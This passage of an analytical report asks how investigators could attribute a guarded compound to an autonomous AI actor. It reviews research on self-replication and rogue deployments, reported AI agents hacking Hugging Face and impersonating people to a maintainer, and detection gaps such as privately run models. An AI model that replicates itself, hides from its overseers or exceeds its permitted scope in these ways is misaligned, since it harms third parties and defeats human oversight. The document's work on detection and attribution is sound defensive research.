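Intermediaries can account for the difference between the second and third rows. If an employer answered every message within seconds, at any hour, and never forgot a detail, the manager would have something striking to report but a guard would not. The guard's account would therefore be almost as likely if the employer were human. An analyst who heard only from guards would put the probability of an AI employer at 0.8 per cent instead of 50.

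An analyst who leaves the AI actor out of the list of competing hypotheses assigns it the zero in the last row, usually without meaning to. No amount of evidence can raise that value. The analyst can add the explanation later, but the idea has to come from outside the calculation.

### Signs with a common cause

An analyst may multiply the ratios only if the signs are independent under each explanation, meaning that once we assume an explanation is true, seeing one sign doesn't make another more likely. Signs at a real site often wouldn't be independent. Suppose the staff have never met their employer, are paid in cryptocurrency, and receive messages from their manager that delete themselves. All three signs might come from one secretive broker who works this way. After the first sign reveals the broker's habits, the analyst learns almost nothing from the other two. If each sign had a ratio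 of 10, the correct probability would then be close to 1 per cent, but multiplying all three ratios would give 50 per cent.

A less obvious version of this mistake affects the evidence that AI is involved at all. Suppose the analyst gets hold of the manager's phone and finds three signs that software is writing the instructions. Each sign has a 90 per cent chance of appearing if the employer is an AI actor, and the same chance if it is a criminal using AI agents. Under the other human explanations the chance is 5 per cent. Suppose also that criminals using AI agents make up one in ten of the human explanations. The probability of a single sign under a human employer is then

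0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135

The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.135, or about 6.7. Multiplying three such ratios gives almost 300, which would raise the probability of an AI actor from 0.1 per cent to about 23 per cent.

That is far too high. After the first sign, a criminal using AI agents is already the likeliest human explanation, and that explanation predicts the second and third signs just as well as an AI actor does. The correct ratio for all three together is

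0.9³ / (0.1 × 0.9³ + 0.9 × 0.05³) ≈ 10

This leaves the probability of an AI actor at about 1 per cent. More signs of the same kind would not raise it, because they only help to establish that software ran the site, not whether a person ordered it to. The ceiling of 10 comes from the one-in-ten share of criminals using AI agents. If that share rose to one in two, the ceiling would fall to 2. Signs of AI therefore become weaker evidence of an AI actor as more criminals use AI agents.

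### Could an AI system do this at all?

The calculation needs a starting probability, which can't be estimated from past cases because nobody has confirmed one like the hypothetical site. The next best evidence is research on whether AI systems could earn money, obtain computing power and keep themselves running without help, and whether they would try.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested some of these abilities with RepliBench, a set of tasks that an AI would need to complete to copy itself across the internet. The tasks include passing identity checks for financial services and buying computing power from a cloud company. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

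AISI cautions that these are simplified versions of real tasks and that the models were "unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", where they would have to complete many steps in a row undetected. The models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there, which an AI employer would need to do to last for months. AISI had also seen no model try to replicate itself without being told to.

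Identity checks were a particular obstacle in AISI's original RepliBench results. They would be a different kind of obstacle for an AI with human helpers, because the helpers have identity documents. Any account the helpers opened would also leave a record in a real person's name.

Other assessments from the same period found similar limits. Models tested in *SOCK* (2025), an academic benchmark for self-replication, had trouble retaining context and making decisions as a group. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged that AI systems could not yet operate by themselves for long periods, because they failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress. That judgement already looks too strong, because five months later OpenAI's agents kept up their attack on Hugging Face for four and a half days, rebuilding their tools whenever they lost them. But OpenAI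 was paying for their computing power, and the hypothetical employer would need to keep operating for months.

In February and March 2026, METR assessed whether the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The assessment covered only what agents could do inside AI companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that the agents could not have hidden a sizeable one from an active investigation by the company.

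This is some of the best evidence available, because METR could read the models' private reasoning and the companies' unpublished information. But METR's independence was limited, because a company could remove details from the report and, until it approved the use of its information, could leave the process without public notice. METR also expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The finding applies to agents whose owner has the logs and can switch off the machines. In a collapsed state the AI would face less capable investigators, but it would also have to find its own money and computing power.

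Money may be the harder problem. *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication* puts the case for worry in simple terms: if a graphics processor costs $1 an hour to rent and an AI can earn $1 an hour with it, the AI can pay for itself and then for copies. Qu and colleagues use a fuller condition:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the agent's expected income over some period. It has to cover the cost of running the model, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. An agent that employed guards would also have to pay wages, rent and fuel.

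An agent may earn little more than its computing costs. In the most modest example Qu and colleagues give, an agent's creator said that it had written more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. One processor at $1 an hour would cost $168 that week, leaving $32 for everything else, including the guards. Qu and colleagues also cite a 2025 test based on real freelance jobs, in which a leading agent completed only 2.5 per cent to a professional standard. They still expect self-funding agents in the near future, because costs are falling and an agent needs to be profitable in only one narrow line of work.

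Rohlf (2024) complains that fears of AI systems replicating out of control are rarely grounded in computer science or in the economics of running such a system. One economic objection is that companies could use AI to do any paid work that a runaway AI could do. They would probably get cheaper computing power and would not need to hide, so competition would push the price of the work below the runaway AI's costs. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could support itself through honest work, but it applies less to fraud or theft.

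The hypothetical site also makes little economic sense, because an AI that could rent computing power in an ordinary data centre would have little reason to run generators in a war zone. The site would make more sense if the AI needed something there besides computing, such as storage or a place without scrutiny, but then the analyst could infer very little from the generators and dishes.

Researchers have built some of the parts of such a system. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software that a person starts once and that then buys its own servers with bitcoin, but the researchers tested it on replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server market. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes AI systems that people release deliberately from those that act on their own initiative. Deliberately released systems seem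 likely to outnumber the others for some time.

There is more evidence that AI agents will sometimes involve people in things the agents were not asked to do. In the 2026 test, an agent posed as people to a software maintainer to try to get malicious code into a real project, and IT Brief UK reports that the maintainer refused. AISI found 19 actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of 122 test runs. AISI deliberately made the conditions permissive, so the rate does not apply to ordinary use.

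This work justifies a starting probability above zero, but probably well below 1 in 1,000, that an AI runs any particular guarded compound. People run a great many such compounds, and no one has found one that an AI runs. The probability should rise as models improve, though nobody can say how quickly.

### Why analysts would probably choose a human label

Because an AI employer is unlikely to begin with, an analyst who names a human employer will usually be right. But the same reasoning would lead the analyst to name a human even in the rare case where the employer was an AI.

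The label would also be partly true in that case. The guards might belong to a militia, as they do at KK Park, and the manager might have a record of smuggling. Anyone who checked those facts in the analyst's report would find them correct and could easily miss the mistake about the employer.

It is also unclear whose job it would be to look further. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, asked 14 practitioners from security, human rights investigation and AI safety how outsiders might detect AI systems beyond human control. They found that the relevant evidence is spread across network traffic, financial records and institutional documents, and no single institution combines these to look for such systems. Sanctions experts who came across the hypothetical site would look for embargo breaches, police abroad would look for fraud victims, and both could do their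 jobs properly without asking whether a person was in charge.

If a specialist did find an AI model sending the instructions, observers would naturally conclude that a criminal was using AI agents, which would be sensible given the earlier calculation. The discovery would correct their answer to the first of the three questions, whether an AI system ran the activity, but it could make them more confident in a wrong answer to the third, whether a person ordered it.

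### What could give the employer away

Human organizations tend to reveal who runs them. A commander appears in a video, partners fall out over money, or somebody buys a house he could not otherwise afford. If a site operated for two years without any sign of a leader, faction or rich owner, that would be evidence for an AI actor, but a covert state operation would also keep its leaders out of sight. No one has publicly identified the people behind the Telegram accounts that recruited Dylan Earl, although the judge was satisfied that Wagner had commissioned the fire. An analyst who noticed the missing leader would therefore probably change the attribution from "scam centre" to "foreign state", which is a worse mistake.

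Staff would also talk, and some might describe strange orders. The practitioners whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed thought the most useful behavioural signs were doing far more than a task requires and applying great sophistication to a trivial goal. For example, a manager might recall getting a 40-page procedure for buying diesel. But a human boss could now have asked a chatbot for the same document, so it is much weaker evidence of an AI than it would have been a few years ago.

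Computing power is a more promising way to detect an AI. The most capable models run mainly in the data centres of a few companies, and an agent has to send a request there, leaving a record, each time it needs the model to work something out. Bollinger and colleagues call this the most reliable point of detection currently available. An AI running on its own machines would send no such requests, but it would need hardware, electricity and cooling, which people can see or trace.

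A record helps only if somebody reads and understands it. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that many of the most useful traces are in private hands, and in June 2026 they had no confirmed incident to test their methods on. Machines running at the site would look much like cryptocurrency mining to an outside monitor, and the AI would look like a paying customer to a cloud company.

These arguments give more reason to expect an eventual correction than an accurate first identification. The analyst with satellite images and two interviews would most likely report a scam centre under militia protection. If that report were wrong, it might never be corrected. Any correction would probably come from an AI company, a cloud provider or an exchange that had noticed something odd in its own records.

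### When would a wrong label matter?

RAND, an American research organization, has tested how officials might respond to an attack when they do not know whether an AI is behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that began in spring 2025. About 50 people played the president's senior security advisers. Roughly a third were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts.

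In the first turn, participants learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the organizers told them that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

The participants wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If the attackers were terrorists, the participants wanted a broad coalition that included China. If the attacker was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help at once to secure networks and stop the spread. They saw these options as mutually exclusive, since the United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its close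 cooperation.

Smith and colleagues also looked for "no-regret" responses, meaning steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles.

The exercises are good evidence that attribution would affect such a decision, but they don't show that officials would get the attribution right. The organizers told participants the answer in the second turn. Even in the first, participants had hints that a real team would not get. They knew the exercise was about advanced AI, and one of their options was to shut down systems to contain AI agents.

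A guarded compound is a much smaller problem than a global cyberattack, but in both cases some responses would do some good even if monitors misidentified the actor, while others depend on identifying it correctly.

| Response | Likely effect if the employer is really an AI actor |
|---|---|
| Closing the site | Stops the work there, though the AI may be running somewhere else |
| Freezing funds at an exchange | Cuts off that money, whoever controls it |
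| Arresting the manager | Removes one helper and may yield his messages, but the AI can hire another |
| Negotiating with the local militia | May get investigators inside, but the militia cannot make promises for the employer |
| Deterring or punishing a supposed state sponsor | Does nothing to the AI and gives the wrongly accused state a grievance |

Closing the site and freezing the money depend on the label more than they appear to. Governments often need to name a person, company or state before they can impose sanctions, and an exchange may want a legal order that names one too. Qu and colleagues suggest that the law could instead apply directly to an agent's assets, so that a court could freeze or seize them without first deciding who owned them. They also point out that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet on the network itself. A freeze therefore works only on money that passes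 through a company willing to block it.

Deterrence fails for a more basic reason. It works by threatening something the other side values, but a wrongly accused government can't stop activity at a site it has nothing to do with. Its denials would be true, but they would sound like any state's denials of a covert operation. If the site kept operating, the accusers might read that as defiance and increase the pressure.

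Investigators could also make the opposite mistake and blame an AI for a site that a government or a criminal had ordered, which would let the people responsible escape blame. A state that had hired the guards might welcome that mistake. Qu and colleagues warn of a similar problem, that full legal personhood for AI agents could shield people who want to avoid liability.

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) offers one way to limit both errors. It proposes that investigators of AI-initiated cyber operations make three separate findings: which state's system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. The paper is about states, but separate findings would help here too. If investigators established that the model at the compound was trained by a Chinese or American company, that would be no reason to blame China or the United States for the site. They would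 also have to distinguish "we do not know who ordered this" from "nobody ordered this", which is a much stronger claim.

Even a small probability of an AI actor can justify a response that takes little effort. If the probability is 1 per cent, asking an AI company to search its records is worthwhile if the benefit of finding a real AI actor would be more than 100 times the burden of asking. But that probability would be a poor reason to drop a well-supported case against a human sponsor.

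## What would help monitors recognize an AI actor?

Analysts could make the easiest improvement on their own by changing how they record their reasoning. They could first add an AI actor to their list of competing hypotheses, because omitting it amounts to giving it zero probability. But "AI" would not work well as another category beside "state" and "crime", because states and criminals also use AI agents. An analyst who had to choose one label could not properly classify a criminal's AI-run operation.

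A separate entry for each of the three questions avoids this problem. Suppose the analyst studying the hypothetical compound has now seen messages on the manager's phone that suggest software writes the instructions. The record might look like this:

| Question | Finding so far | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Did an AI system run the site? | Probably, with moderate confidence | A credible witness who has watched a person write the instructions |
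| Whose system was it? | Unknown | A match in a provider's logs, or a seized machine |
| Did a person order what it did? | Unknown | The original instructions and a record of what the system did afterwards |

The analyst should fill in the last column before the new evidence arrives, because almost anything can seem to fit an AI employer in hindsight.

This works only if "unknown" is an acceptable finding. Police or an AI company can then see what is still missing, whereas "criminal using AI agents" would fill the third row with a guess. A client who wants a name may find "unknown" unsatisfying. A busy team can also easily forget a case marked unknown, so the record should include a date to review it.

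These habits make analysts more likely to look for evidence and understand it, though they don't produce any. The search may also be getting easier. Tim Chang of the security company Thales told IT Brew that AI has helped attackers disguise their work but also helped defenders examine traffic.

### Searching a provider's logs

Neither a victim nor the company running the model can easily link an agent's actions to the customer account behind them. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make that link. An investigator places a distinctive piece of content, called a canary, where the agent will read it. The agent normally passes what it reads to its model, so the canary ends up in the company's logs. The investigator then asks the company to search for the canary in logs from shortly before and after the agent read it.

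The simplest canary is a made-up reference code. At the hypothetical compound, the manager might put an unusual invoice number in his next message to the employer. If that number appeared in an AI company's logs moments later, it would be strong evidence that a model was reading his messages, and the logs would show whose account it was using. A honeypot also contains planted text, but researchers have to wait for the agent to react to it, while a canary works even if the agent ignores it.

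In tests by Chocron and colleagues, a search recovered every code planted in conversations and every code that reached the model in hacking exercises. Some codes never get that far, because other software may first shorten a web page or mishear a phone call. The researchers therefore also tried canaries that depend on meaning, such as a caller's mood or the purpose of a page. Many sessions share any one of these traits, so the investigator secretly chooses a set of them, K, from a longer list. A session x is a match if

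|P(x) ∩ K| ≥ m

Here P(x) is the set of traits a classifier detects in the session, and m is the number of chosen traits that P(x) must include.

With five planted traits and a threshold of three, the search found 96.4 per cent of the marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5 per cent of the others. A hypothetical company with 10,000 other conversations in progress would get about 150 false matches along with the one it wanted. With nine traits and a threshold of six, it would get about 20 false matches, but the search would find 79 per cent of marked conversations. The researchers sensibly treat the result as a list of candidates for staff to review.

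The method is still a research proposal. Chocron and colleagues tested it on synthetic conversations, archived web pages and hacking exercises they built themselves, so its accuracy on a company's real logs is uncertain.

Only an authorized body, such as a police force, a platform's abuse team or an infrastructure provider, could request a search. A conflict researcher would have to persuade one of them to make the request. The company would search its own logs, keep unrelated sessions private and record each request so that auditors could check it. Without these safeguards, a government could use the same method to find out whose AI assistant had read a dissident's website.

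A company may also be reluctant to answer, because confirming a match could provide evidence against a customer or, as in the Hugging Face case, against the company itself. Chocron and colleagues assume that the company is honest. Hugging Face would also have had to ask several companies, since it didn't know whose model had attacked it. A search limited to customer accounts could have missed agents in OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI says it is centralizing its response to incidents, which should make a request more likely to reach someone who knows about such tests.

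A match shows that an AI was involved and identifies an account, although someone may have stolen access to it. The session's instructions may also show whether a person ordered the activity, but the account holder is not always to blame. For example, if hidden text on a web page redirects someone's agent, the order came from whoever wrote the page.

### Identifiers and signatures

Agents could also carry identification. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, much as each aircraft has its own. People dealing with the system could use the ID to look up information about it. Chan and colleagues consider IDs most worthwhile where an AI could have a large effect, for example by making financial transactions or contacting people. An AI that employed guards would have to contact them and pay them.

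*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an earlier proposal, suggests that companies deploying AI agents attach an identifier to some of the agents' outputs, such as purchases. The identifier could link each action to the agent's user, developer and deployer. A bank that received a payment order with this identifier would know that an AI was involved and whom to ask about it, but it wouldn't know whether anyone had told the agent to make the payment.

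Websites can already identify some AI agents by their digital signatures. HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard published in 2024, lets software sign its requests with a secret key. A website can check the signature against a public key from the software's owner. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests this way, so a website can tell that the visitor is OpenAI's agent, but not which customer sent it.

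An agent without an ID can still pass for a person or an ordinary script. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that IDs could be stolen, in which case a valid ID would point to the wrong owner. It also suggests that businesses and people could demand an agent's ID before cooperating with it. Banks and online shops might do this, but a landlord in a collapsed state would deal with the manager, a person with no reason to show an AI's ID.

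### Checking who rents the computers

Companies that rent out computing power could check their customers as banks do, by verifying their identities and looking into unusual activity. This would help monitors establish whose system was involved and might lead them to a person who knew what the system had been told to do.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identities of foreign customers. More recent restrictions have focused on China. On 16 November 2026, the department took steps to limit Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips rented in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Providers can apply such limits only if they know who their customers are, but knowing a customer's nationality does little to show whether an AI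 is acting without orders.

If a broker opened the account for the AI, the check would give investigators only his name, which they might also get by tracing the guards' wages. The check could still help if the provider's records linked him to other machines or payments. A rule that covered only very large computing jobs would probably miss the compound, because sending messages and making payments with an existing model takes far less computing power than training a new one.

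### What AI companies have to report

California, New York and the European Union all have laws that require some AI companies to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state opened a registration portal for large developers on 10 November. The EU AI Act requires reports from companies that provide general-purpose models it classes as posing systemic risk.

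| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Who else might learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Other US authorities, if the office passes the report on |
| RAISE Act | DIGIT, an office in New York's financial regulator | 72 hours | Other authorities, if DIGIT passes the report on; the public gets a yearly summary |
| EU AI Act | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The duty does not include telling the victim |

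Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) explains that New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when a company determines that an incident has happened or learns facts that make it reasonable to think so. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that the law can apply to a developer headquartered elsewhere if its model operates in the state.

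A victim might never hear about a report, because New York's reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out, and California has a similar exemption. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026), New York's information can reach others through the yearly summary and referrals to other authorities. Foreign investigators would depend on one of those authorities deciding to tell them.

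Many incidents would not have to be reported. Under New York's RAISE Act, a developer must report losing control of a model if this causes death or bodily injury. The law's definition of catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. SB 53 has similar thresholds, and Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's hack. The RAISE Act would probably not cover a similar intrusion either if nobody was hurt, and it would be even less likely to cover an AI quietly paying warehouse guards.

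The EU's rules may apply more broadly. The voluntary code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which could include an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face. But most of the agents in that case ran on an unreleased research model, so the company could dispute whether the duty applied.

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has asked the state to expand SB 53 and wants developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face intrusion fits this description well. Monitoring would help the developer discover an attack, but the victim would learn of it only if the developer also had to tell them.

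A bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to report events such as loss of control, but only if they occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the bill's sponsors cited the Hugging Face intrusion as an example, although the draft predates the intrusion's disclosure. OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they attacked, so the reporting duty might not have covered the incident.

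New York will also let members of the public report suspected incidents to DIGIT. Someone who had noticed the compound could report it, but DIGIT would have the same difficulty as Hugging Face in working out which company to ask.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which each mention the channel in one sentence without defining an incident.

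In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that one likely trigger for using the channel would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. He said both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital.

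A working channel between governments could help one of them find out whose system was involved and whether anyone had ordered the attack. If an American company's test agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computer systems, the US government could explain what had happened before China decided it was under attack. China would still have to judge whether the explanation was true.

Before the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue there would create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, he emphasized a different result, an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. It is unclear whether the alert channel is operating yet.

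Even if it is, UN experts and the government of a third country would not be part of it. The two countries would probably discuss the compound only if it harmed one of them, or if one had already linked it to a company at home.

### A model that no company runs

An AI actor is hardest to recognize when it runs on private machines using an open-weight or stolen model, because no outside company has a record of what the model does. There are also good reasons to run a model privately. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to investigate the intrusion, which kept the stolen credentials in its logs from leaving the company.

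Chocron and colleagues exclude privately run models from their method because these models have no provider that could search its logs. An agent running on such a model would carry an ID or sign its requests only if whoever set it up had arranged this. Nobody would be renting it computing power, although a hardware seller might remember a large order. A developer that has published a model's weights, the files that hold what the model has learned, usually can't see what happens on other people's computers, so it would have nothing to report. The two governments could exchange only what they already knew.

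A developer may notice that someone has copied a model's weights, which might give some warning. But under the RAISE Act, such a theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If developers had to report every such theft, investigators would have a reason to watch for the stolen model before it hurt anyone.

Investigators may also be able to recognize a model from its writing, as in the decoy experiments. They would then know which model produced the text but not who was running it, and thousands of people may have downloaded the same open-weight model.

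Most capable agents do not currently run this way, according to Chocron and colleagues. Even criminals tend to use company-hosted models, because these are easier to set up and often more capable. Provider logs are therefore worth searching, even though they cannot cover every case.

For a privately run model, monitors would have to rely on physical evidence, payments and the people who maintain the machines. The machines would be the best evidence, because their logs might contain the answers to all three questions. But someone would have to reach them before the logs disappeared, and in a collapsed state, militiamen looking for something to sell might get there first. Without the machines, an analyst might establish that an AI was probably running the site but would usually have to record the other two answers as "unknown".

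### False alarms and false excuses

Adding an AI actor to the list will produce some false alarms and, as with the honeypot, these could easily outnumber the real cases. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI actors are behind 10 of 10,000 unexplained activities, and that analysts wrongly apply the label to 1 per cent of the others. The analysts would blame an AI for about 100 activities that people had ordered.

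The label could also give guilty people an excuse. A government accused of running the compound could say that one of its AI agents had exceeded its instructions. This might be a better excuse than falsely blaming another country, which would deny it and might produce evidence. Some signs of an AI would also be easy to fake, since anyone can ask a model to write a few messages.

People who want AI on the list have two replies. The first is that analysts should require positive evidence, such as provider logs or a canary match, and should never choose the AI label just because they have run out of human suspects. If this reduced false alarms to one in 10,000, there would be about one false attribution in the example. If analysts recognized only half of the real cases, five of their six AI attributions would then be correct. Missing the other five real cases would be a real drawback, but those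 cases would stay marked as unknown, and somebody could return to them.

The second reply is that calling something an AI actor should not end the search for a responsible person. Nobody ordered the attack on Hugging Face, but people at OpenAI chose to test the models with some safeguards switched off. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* concludes that "whoever removes known safety measures owns what happens next." If the law took that view, "the AI did it" would be a much less useful excuse. That rule would not settle every case, because someone whose agent was hijacked by a stranger might not have removed any safeguards.

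Governments could also discourage the excuse of blaming an AI by promising to keep people in charge. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the US and China had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. If either government later blamed an AI for such an operation, it would be admitting that it broke its promise. But the agreement did not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It also would not cover activity smaller than a major military operation, such as a warehouse with a few guards.

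Anyone who claims an AI acted alone should have to produce the instructions and logs and let outsiders examine them, as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood Research. The model provider's copy of the logs would be especially useful, because a customer could not easily alter it. If the model ran on private machines, the only logs would belong to the person making the claim, who could have edited them. In that case, investigators should answer the third question "unknown" and keep looking for whoever paid for the machines.
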